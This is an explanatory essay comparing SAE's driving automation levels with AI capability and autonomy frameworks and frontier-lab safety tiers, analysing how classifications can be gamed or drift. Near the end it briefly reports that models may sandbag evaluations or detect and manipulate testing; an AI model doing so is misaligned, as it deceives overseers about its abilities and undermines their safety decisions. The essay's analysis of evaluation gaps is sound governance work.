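# How level and tier frameworks for AI can be gamed, how their definitions drift, and which designs resist it

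## The parts of a level framework, shown on the driving automation levels

A level framework is a scheme that sorts systems into ordered classes and attaches a meaning, and often duties, to each class. The driving automation levels are probably the most familiar example in technology. They run from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a machine can drive wherever a person could. SAE International, an association of automotive and aerospace engineers, publishes them in a document numbered J3016. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have since set similar tiers for capability in their safety policies, and researchers have proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) and levels of autonomy for AI agents. Several of these schemes are modeled on the six driving levels. Once a level brings duties or prestige,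 developers have an incentive to influence which level their system receives.

A small difference in how a vehicle is helped remotely can change its level. A driverless taxi stops behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The taxi signals a person in the company's operations centre. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for J3016, explained that the taxi is Level 3 if that person steers it past the obstacle with a joystick, but Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the taxi performs the manoeuvre itself.

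At Level 3, the company needs a qualified person who is ready to take over whenever the system requests it. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe stop without anyone's help. Wendling pointed out that German law already prohibited a Level 3 system from handing control back to the user in a safety-critical or time-critical situation, so the manufacturer has to build a system that can handle such situations itself.

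Any level framework has five parts, and the taxi touches most of them:

- The property graded. For the taxi, this is how a person and a machine divide the work of driving.
- The thresholds, which are the stated conditions that separate one level from the next.
- The classifying party, meaning whoever decides which level a system is in. This may be the developer, an auditor or a public authority. Where the developer decides, the arrangement is self-classification.
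- The consequences of a level, such as a legal duty, a required safeguard or a selling point.
- The rule for revising the framework, which settles who may change the definitions and how.

Each part also gives people a way to change a system's label, or what the label is worth, without changing the system much.

### What J3016 grades

The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Four terms carry most of its definitions.

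The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. It has six subtasks: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. J3016 excludes deciding where to go and when to leave from the task.

Object and event detection and response refers to two of those subtasks together, monitoring and responding. It covers noticing a pedestrian, recognising what the pedestrian is doing, preparing to brake and then braking. A system can steer and hold its speed very well and still do this part incompletely.

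Fallback is the response when a system can no longer do its share of the driving, either because something has failed or because the vehicle is leaving the conditions the system can handle. A person may resume driving, or the person or the system may bring the vehicle to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A system may be able to drive without being able to perform the fallback.

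The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker intends a feature to work. It can include types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and geographical boundaries. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Driving automation also has to be *sustained*, which means that the system keeps doing its part of the task from one external event to the next. Automatic emergency braking does not count because it intervenes only for a moment. Conventional cruise control is not sustained in this sense either, because it holds its speed whatever the car in front is doing.

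### Five questions that yield six levels

Six carmakers, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, began a joint research project on automation levels in 2013. The project produced five yes-or-no questions for designers, which Tellis set out as a flow chart in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*. The questions follow the order of the five criteria in J3016. A designer starts at the top and stops at the first answer that determines the level.

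| Question about the feature | Answer that fixes the level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does it perform sustained control of steering or speed in response to objects or events? | No | 0, No Driving Automation |
| Does it control both steering and speed? | No | 1, Driver Assistance |
| Must the driver supervise it in normal operation? | Yes | 2, Partial Driving Automation |
| Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? | Yes | 3, Conditional Driving Automation |
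| Does it have a limited scope of operation? | Yes | 4, High Driving Automation |
| The same question | No | 5, Full Driving Automation |

The thresholds are therefore based on different things. The first two concern control of the vehicle's motion, the third concerns detection and response, the fourth concerns fallback, and the last concerns the operational design domain. J3016 also combines what a system does and where it does it into a single number, although the two are independent, which SAE International acknowledges is a simplification.

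A lane-keeping feature shows how the procedure works at the lower levels. Suppose a car nudges the steering when it drifts towards a lane marking. The intervention is momentary, so the answer to the first question is no, and the feature doesn't raise the car above Level 0. SAE International calls such features lane keeping assistance and excludes them from the taxonomy. Now suppose the maker rewrites the software so that the car steers continuously to stay in the middle of the lane. The answer to the first question becomes yes, but the answer to the second is no because the driver still controls the speed. The feature, now called lane centring, is Level 1. If the maker combines it with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, the second answer also becomes yes. The combined feature is no higher than Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

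Product names are a poor guide to these distinctions, because specialists can evidently read one name in two ways. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of J3016 and its critics, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) place lane keeping assistance at Level 1 because they take the phrase to mean a system that helps keep the car centred.

A driverless taxi service that operates inside a mapped city centre illustrates the upper levels. Its system controls both steering and speed, which puts it above Levels 0 and 1, and nobody has to supervise it in normal operation, which puts it above Level 2. For the fourth question, SAE International describes a vehicle of this type that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Because it reaches a safe stop by itself, it is above Level 3. It cannot leave the city centre, so the fifth question places it at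 Level 4. A driverless vehicle reaches Level 5 only if it can drive on any road in its region, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage.

Remote help makes the fourth question harder than Wendling's example suggests. A remote worker may look through the taxi's cameras, see that the object in its lane is an empty bag and tell it to drive on. This is remote assistance, and the taxi remains Level 4. A remote worker may even drive a Level 4 vehicle back to its yard after a breakdown, if the vehicle had already parked itself safely. But if the design relies on the remote worker to perform the fallback, even occasionally, the feature is Level 3. Someone watching a taxi move under remote control could not tell these cases apart. The level depends on what the system would have done if nobody had responded, which the company is best placed to know.

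### Four properties of the driving levels

Levels apply to features, not vehicles. One car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 assistant for motorways, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is that of the feature the driver has switched on. "A Level 4 car" could therefore mean a taxi with no driver or an ordinary car that parks itself. SAE International recommends longer phrases that distinguish a vehicle *equipped* with a system from one that the system is *operating*. In the carmakers' project, according to Tellis, the levels instead apply to the set of all functions that a driver can engage at the same time, which makes it unnecessary to define a "feature". The choice of unit can affect the result. A car with separate Level 1 features for steering and speed has two Level 1 features when each feature is classified separately, but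 Level 2 capability when they are classified as a set.

The second property is that the manufacturer's design intent, meaning what it says a feature is designed to do, sets the level. SAE International states that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify a feature's level. A hundred successful stops on the shoulder would show that a car can reach the shoulder, but not that its manufacturer designed it to do so every time without relying on a person. The manufacturer assigns the level based on its knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing, and also decides the feature's operational design domain and proper use.

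This rule has some surprising results. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. A user who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, under the taxonomy, the person ready to take over. A prototype designed as Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it on public roads. The manufacturer's reasons can also matter. A system that can drive on every road in the United States but is not used abroad still qualifies as Level 5 if the reason is foreign law or the lack of a business case, but it is Level 4 if the technology cannot handle roads outside the country.

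This rule makes sense for a document that names designs. Drivers would learn very little about what the maker expects of them from a level that changed with every malfunction. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on NewlyPossible.org, treats a developer's stated level and operating domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. But the rule leaves most of the evidence with the developer, who has the most to gain from the label. Outsiders can still object. SAE International accepts that someone may properly say a feature fails the definition of Level 4 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for fallback. Wendling told SAE International's editors that a company that promised Level 3 and delivered Level 2 would face serious liability, and that competitors would probably call it out. Both checks come after the company has made its claim and require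 someone to find out how the feature really works.

Third, the numbers do not rank safety. SAE International describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers are names and Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are simple. A Level 3 feature that has to handle mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer. The levels also do not describe reliability. Philip Koopman, a critic of how people use the levels, observes in *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) that a car that pulled over every kilometre and waited for its driver could be Level 4, and so could a taxi that never failed inside its permitted area.

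The levels do have an order, though, based on how much of the driving the person has handed over. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, the final report of the carmakers' project, notes that higher levels include the functions of lower ones and that each step reduces the driver's role. Readers easily mistake this order for a ranking of merit, and numbering the six levels consecutively encourages the mistake.

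The fourth property is the change between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility for the driving task passes from the human to the system. At Level 2, the feature controls steering and speed but cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver must watch for them the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all the detection and response within its domain. The user may stop watching but must take over when the system issues a request or when something on the vehicle obviously breaks. After a request, the system keeps driving for at least several seconds. Hands-free driving does not by itself make a system Level 3. Wendling classed General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise as Level 2 because it did not guarantee a warning whenever something went wrong. J3016 assigns responsibility for driving tasks but does not settle who is legally liable after a crash.

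Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 is expensive for developers. According to Tellis's summary, the sensing in a Level 2 feature should be predictable and repeatable. At Level 3 it should detect every relevant object within the domain, respond appropriately, and recognise an approaching limit early enough to bring back a driver who has stopped paying attention. Levels 4 and 5 need almost the same sensing, except that they must also find a safe place to stop. Tellis adds that a way to draw an inattentive driver back in still "requires invention". In a level framework, this threshold is a notch, a jump in cost or duty where a small change in the system makes a large difference to its developer. A company whose feature handles nearly everything sits just below the notch, and suppliers began to advertise "Level 2+" at this point, a label that J3016 does not contain.

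### Editions from 2014 to the present

The levels are based on a classification that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) produced as part of a study on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE's task force largely adopted it, added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names to fit and supplied supporting definitions. SAE published the first edition of J3016 in January 2014. The In Compliance Magazine article *SAE Publishes New J3016 Information Report* announced it under a slightly different title and as an information report, whereas later editions are recommended practices.

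SAE International (2016) revised the document in September 2016. The revision kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of 2014, clarified what separates Levels 0, 1 and 2, and explained more fully what the taxonomy applies to. In the June 2018 edition, SAE International added several terms, corrected a few errors and expanded the discussion of points that readers often misunderstood. It developed the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes an equivalent text as ISO/SAE PAS 22736. That edition introduced the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance that determines the answer in the case of the stuck taxi.

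That last revision moved a boundary while the six levels kept their names. Earlier editions recognised vehicles designed for driverless operation only at Levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition also allows for one at Level 3, if a remote person can respond to the system's requests and to evident vehicle failures. The committee did this by changing the definition of a type of vehicle. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe a general movement in this direction over the document's first ten years. It began with technical vocabulary, then gave more recognition to human roles, and later included fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

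The April 2021 edition is still the latest, but a successor is in development. The German standards body DIN lists a project under the same title that began in August 2023, with the planned number ISO/SAE CD TS 22736. The British standards body BSI marks the ISO/SAE document as current but under review.

A joint working group of SAE and ISO experts prepared the 2021 edition. SAE's rules have its members take part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The group's guiding principles include consistency with earlier work, which discourages sudden changes, and consistency with current industry practice. The second principle keeps the vocabulary useful to engineers, but it also means that manufacturers' existing practices help shape the definitions they use to classify their own products.

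### The criticism of J3016 and the reply

Critics make two general complaints about J3016, that it sets no safety requirements and that ordinary users find it unclear.

Koopman writes that J3016 is not a safety standard and isn't presented as one, but that a vehicle that did only what its definitions require would probably be unsafe at Levels 2 and 3. People are bad at supervising automation, and they get worse as the automation improves. A Level 2 car therefore needs an effective way to check that the driver is paying attention, which J3016 treats as optional. At Level 3, the user may have been told that the car drives itself, yet must react to "evident" vehicle failures that may come without warning. Somebody watching a film may not recognize a failure that would be evident to an automotive engineer. Koopman's remedies include driver monitoring that works even when the driver has no part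 in the driving, and automatic detection of every failure that matters, with a stop in the lane as a last resort where traffic conditions make that acceptably safe. He also suggests building a Level 4 system instead.

SAE International answers that J3016 is a convention for naming roles. It states that the document imposes no requirements, and that a feature that falls short of Level 4 is not for that reason "non-compliant" or "unsafe". This seems an adequate reply to Koopman, who concedes most of it himself. He objects to people reading "Level 3" on a car as a certificate. Safety rules can come from elsewhere, and regulators have begun to issue them. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported in June that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems had been formally approved, and its *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems*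 (2026) reported in August on a mandatory Chinese standard.

The complaint about clarity is harder to answer. Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven European experts, reviewed earlier research, and looked at media reports and owners' manuals. They conclude that the middle levels confuse people, that the public treats the numbers as a ranking whatever the document states, and that a single scale should not merge what a system can do with what a person must do. They cite research finding that, before the first car with a Level 3 system entered the European market, 92 percent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

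This evidence shows more clearly that people are confused than why they are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a workshop of seven people cannot show how common a misunderstanding is, and advertising and brand names may have contributed as much to the survey figure as J3016 did. The manuals support this possibility. Kim and colleagues found that manuals for Level 2 systems from several manufacturers, including Ford, BMW and Nissan, used the maker's own product names and left out the SAE levels. Drivers are more likely to meet the levels in news reports, marketing and showrooms. Some proposals would replace the numbers with a few named driving modes to reduce the confusion, but Kim and colleagues accept that a clearly better taxonomy is not easy to produce.

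Wendling replied to SAE International's editors that J3016 is an engineering standard, "not really aimed at the general public", and that SAE had issued a simplified version for everyone else. She said the levels could have been drawn differently, but that they are comprehensive and coherent, and that without them her critics would have no shared language for their complaints. That is a fair point, but her account of the standard's audience fits poorly with the aims stated at the front of the document. There, SAE International says the taxonomy should be useful in law, media and public discourse as well as in engineering, and should help settle questions of scope in laws and regulations. Governments began using the levels early. Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart* records that the US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its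 Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. A public authority that adopts the levels also adopts the rule that the manufacturer assigns them, unless it writes its own rule.

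## How AI systems are placed in levels

AI researchers and companies borrowed numbered levels from driving automation, but their frameworks measure different things. Some rank how well a system performs, others describe how much a person takes part in its work, and AI companies' safety policies describe how much harm its abilities could do. One system can therefore have several levels at once, and it may have a high number in one framework and a low number in another.

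### Levels of AGI

The best-known ranking of performance comes from Google DeepMind. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues examined nine definitions of artificial general intelligence. They argued that a series of stages would be more useful than a single endpoint, and cited the levels of driving automation as a precedent because a standard set had helped people discuss policy and progress clearly.

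The framework grades AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance, and it is rated either narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

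| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowdwork done by people |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
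| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

The last column describes 2023 only, and models have advanced a great deal since then. The thresholds are harder to apply than they look because a percentile depends on the population used for comparison. Morris and colleagues chose adults who already have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. For other skills, the right population is less obvious. A system might write better programs than 60 percent of people who have taken a programming course, but better than only 20 percent of professional programmers. It would be rated Competent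 against the first group and at most Emerging against the second.

The group a system is compared with can easily shift. "Levels of AGI" sets the Expert threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but it estimates that DALL-E 2, an image generator, is at that level because its images are better than most people could draw. An image can be better than most people's drawings without being better than those of 90% of illustrators.

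"Levels of AGI" adds that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, since most users cannot write prompts that produce its best work. The model's level therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its best performance. One of the paper's six principles is to count a system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The paper also calls for benchmarks that approximate real use. DALL-E 2 could receive a different level depending on which of these standards is applied.

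The general column has no test. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues provide no list of tasks or benchmark. They leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory, and whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They write that a system can be assumed to have a level if it passes the majority of a future benchmark, but shortly afterwards they decline to name a pass mark and say they expect it to be very high, though probably not 100 percent. A system that passed 70 percent of the tasks would qualify under the first statement but probably fail under the second.

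They acknowledge most of these gaps and say that choosing the tasks is too complex for one group of authors and needs many perspectives. Still, their framework is more precise about depth than about breadth, and breadth separates AGI from a good chess program. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper led from Google, starts from the same weakness. It attributes much of the difficulty in communicating progress to a lack of empirical grounding, and proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. This taxonomy would help with the missing list of tasks, but would not by itself settle how many of them a system must pass.

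The rest of the framework is even looser. Morris and colleagues do not say who should classify systems. They placed the example systems themselves and describe the placements as approximate. They also suggest that documentation for advanced models should list each model's mix of performance levels, which would usually mean that developers grade their own models. A level imposes no duties, and its main consequence is prestige, although the paper links levels to kinds of risk, such as job displacement at Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks, so a system's level could change because the tasks had changed.

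The same paper has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from Level 0, where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to Level 5, where AI is a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels practical. Morris and colleagues expect AI to work as a collaborator once it reaches Competent AGI, and as a fully autonomous agent only at Virtuoso AGI or above. A designer may still choose a lower level than the technology allows. Morris and colleagues point out that a car capable of Level 5 driving automation would probably count as a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI, but people would still want a car with no automation for driving lessons or tests.

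### Levels of agent autonomy

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more models, that acts in an environment such as a web browser. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) go further than Morris and colleagues in separating what an agent does alone from what it can do. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without involvement from its user, who may be a person or another AI agent.

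One paper describes the same research agent five times to show that capability need not determine the level. Only the user's role changes, while the model, tools, computer and request stay the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the research agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
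| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user works | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the plan and the work, and takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
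| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or has to confirm a decision | Supplies credentials, approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The reasoning resembles J3016's rule of design intent. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator but processes calculations all day in the background without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

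The proposed test follows this idea less closely. In this test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and it is Level 5 if it reaches a chosen score on all the main ones. If it falls short, a user adds approvals and rejections, then advice, and so on, until the agent reaches that score. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to get there.

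Suppose an agent scores 70 percent alone, 85 percent with approvals and 95 percent with advice as well. It is Level 5 if *T* is 65 percent, Level 4 if *T* is 80 percent and Level 3 if *T* is 90 percent. Harder tasks would also lower the level. The test reflects some design decisions, since an agent that has to wait for approval will stall when nobody is there to approve. But it also measures how good the agent is, which the definition had set aside. A developer could honestly describe an agent as Level 5 by design, yet the agent could test as Level 3 because it made too many mistakes alone.

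Feng and colleagues' scale, on its own, gives no one the job of assigning levels and attaches no consequence to them. They suggest that an outside body could issue certificates that cap an agent's autonomy, which would add both. They set no rule for revising the levels.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels more directly. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The "principal" in its scale is whoever directs the system, usually one or more people.

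| Level | What the system can do | What remains for the principal |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, No autonomy | Act only as the principal dictates | All direction |
| A.1, Restricted | Carry out a single automated task | Direct oversight of all other tasks |
| A.2, Partial | Carry out a range of automated tasks | Staying engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3, Intermediate | Perform the majority of tasks independently | Input on critical determinations |
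| A.4, High | Perform all tasks in certain circumstances | Oversight when those circumstances do not hold |
| A.5, Full | Perform all tasks | Nothing |

The adaptation drops the distinction between driving Levels 3 and 4, since no threshold in the A scale depends on who performs the fallback. A.3 and A.4 therefore shouldn't be read as equivalent to the driving levels with the same numbers. An A.4 system brings the principal back when conditions are wrong, which in a car would suggest Level 3. An A.3 system relies on the principal for critical decisions, whereas a Level 3 car makes its own driving decisions until it asks someone to take over.

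The same system can get very different ratings on the two scales for agents. Feng and colleagues treat the calculator agent as highly autonomous because it runs without supervision, but it looks like A.1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording because it carries out a single automated task.

The research agent is harder to place on the A scale because its level depends on what counts as "the system". Its operator version is Level 1 in Feng and colleagues' framework. But the same model with the same tools can produce the whole report alone, at least from sources that need no password, which fits A.4. If the system includes the interface that keeps the user in charge, the level drops to A.1 or A.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that one underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and the tools built around it. This favours including the interface, though they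 make the point about a different property.

The two frameworks still disagree when the interface is included. The approver version is Level 4 under Feng and colleagues' definitions because it contacts the user only when something blocks it. But if the user must approve consequential actions, the agent relies on a person for critical determinations, which makes it A.3. The observer version is Level 5 because the user has no means of taking part. It reaches A.5 only if it can perform *all* tasks, so A.4 is the safer reading for an agent that writes research reports. These placements are inferred from the two sets of definitions, and a developer could argue for others.

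Shared terms with different meanings add to the confusion. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for the AI's role at autonomy Level 2, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at Level 3. "Collaborator" is Level 3 in Morris's scheme and Level 2 in Feng's. A company that advertises a "Level 3 agent" therefore tells customers very little unless it names the scheme.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents on autonomy, goal complexity, generality and efficacy, which is an agent's power to affect its environment. They give generality five grades because they object, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), that Morris and colleagues treated it as a binary property. For any agent that can do more than observe, the efficacy grade works like a sum of scores for impact and environment. Minor, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3. The environment adds 0 if it is simulated,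 1 if the agent reaches the real world only through people, and 2 if the agent acts on physical objects. A research agent whose report has a minor effect through its readers would score 1 + 1, which is grade E.2.

Many current agents do not fit neatly into this matrix's categories. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a financial system that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. It acts on the real world without a human intermediary but touches no physical object, so neither the middle category nor the top one fully describes it. They acknowledge that the matrix gives only initial guidance and that particular sectors need closer analysis. They intend it to help regulators match oversight to an agent's profile, but they do not say who should grade the agents.

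### Company safety policies in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links thresholds of dangerous ability to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, which appears to have still been the latest version in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, from April 2025. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and has since added Tracked Capability Levels alongside its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs).

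| Company | Domains | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | One for each domain |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each domain |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | One or more CCLs in each of the main domains |

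The domains only partly overlap. Cybersecurity is one of OpenAI's three domains, while Anthropic's current list has no separate threshold for it. A model could therefore be in one company's top tier for an ability that has no tier in another company's policy.

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so their wording can be compared. Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles and this is plausibly due in large part to automation. For the second condition, the rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI.

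In Anthropic's example of doubling, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for ninefold progress. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of progress, or 81-fold (9 × 9). The company adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI has two thresholds for the danger that a model speeds up AI research. A model is High if its effect, measured against OpenAI's researchers in 2024, equals giving each of them a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds is a model that can fully automate the work of any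 team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost.

If automation tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would meet Anthropic's speed test but fall well short of OpenAI's test for Critical. OpenAI's baseline is also fixed in 2024, while Anthropic's depends on its own record and expectations. These thresholds are specific enough to argue about, which is an advantage over "most cognitive tasks", but they can't be used to rank one company's models against another's.

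In every case, the developer classifies its own system. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review the assessment.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. The board and the trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the risk. Anthropic has committed to a full outside review at least whenever a model crosses the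 AI research threshold and the public report omits important information. People inside the company judge whether those two conditions are met. The trust can also request a full outside review.

OpenAI's policy is the clearest about what happens when a model reaches a threshold. If a model is rated High, the company must have security controls in place during development and, in most cases, safeguards against misuse before release, though a High rating for self-improvement requires only the security controls. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. It had not specified those safeguards when it wrote the policy, so it committed to halt further development until it does. The step from High to Critical is therefore a notch in the strict sense, because a small increase in capability can change the requirement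 from adding safeguards before release to halting development.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It also committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The current policy instead lists, beside each threshold, Anthropic's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic states it cannot commit to following alone. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to maintain "ASL-3 protections", such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs and access controls for trusted users, so the label remains in use even though the system of levels it came from has been dropped.

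Google DeepMind's approach lies between these two. When a model reaches a CCL, the approach calls for stronger security and a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases the model.

Under Anthropic's explicit rule for revisions, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes the new text with a record of what changed by the day it takes effect. Version 3.4 was the fifth version in less than five months.

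OpenAI's policy is less settled. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that OpenAI would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but the company does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by early December. The April 2025 version therefore remains the reference for High and Critical.

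OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company notes that its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A claim that a model is below an OpenAI threshold is therefore incomplete unless it names the document that sets the threshold.

### Where the driving comparison stops

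The five user roles resemble the driving levels most closely. Both the roles and J3016 describe how a person and a machine divide the work, and in both the designer's intention determines the level. A carmaker can lower a feature's level by requiring the driver to supervise it. A developer can move an agent from Level 5 to Level 4 by adding a point where it must ask for approval. Both new labels are accurate because the division of work has changed.

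AI scales are only loosely comparable to J3016's driving levels, because driving is a bounded activity whose subtasks J3016 lists. There is no such list for "all tasks" in the A scale or "most cognitive tasks" in the levels of AGI. The words "full" and "general" imply an endpoint that nobody has defined.

Safety tiers differ from driving levels in a more basic way, because they describe a dangerous ability that a developer discovers by testing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that, after expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed in that tier.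 The company released it two days later with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra's tier depended on what the model could do when testers gave it the right tools, which a description of its intended use could not have shown.

An AI developer can honestly believe that a model is below a threshold and be wrong because the tests were too easy or the elicitation too weak to reveal the ability. A carmaker, by contrast, largely settles its system's level by honestly stating its design intent. An AI model can also distort its own test results. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model responds to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from its performance under real conditions, among the abilities it studies. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

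J3016's levels do not rank safety, whereas an AI tier named Critical is supposed to be worse than one named High. A carmaker usually benefits from a higher level, at least in its advertising. For an AI developer, a higher tier means more safeguards and delay, but it is also evidence that the model is capable, so the developer has some reason to want a higher tier as well as reasons to avoid one.

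The policies themselves do not fully separate ability from division of work. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to act on their own and deceive. The company could bring a system below that threshold by restricting its access without changing the model, and this would reduce the danger as well as change the label.

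Other thresholds mention human involvement in a way that is easier to game. Feng and colleagues criticise safety policies that use success at an autonomous task as a sign of risk. They compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that needs a user's approval first. A test of autonomous success would count only the first as dangerous, although the second can do the same after a single click. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical ability in cybersecurity covers a model that finds and develops serious exploits in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". Read literally, this definition would exclude a model that did all of this but needed someone to press a button along the way.

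## Labels placed between levels

An intermediate label names a position between two defined levels. The best-known example is "Level 2+", which suggests that a car has nearly reached Level 3, while the carmaker and the driver keep the duties of Level 2. Carmakers have an incentive to use the label because it lets them suggest progress without paying for the expensive move to Level 3.

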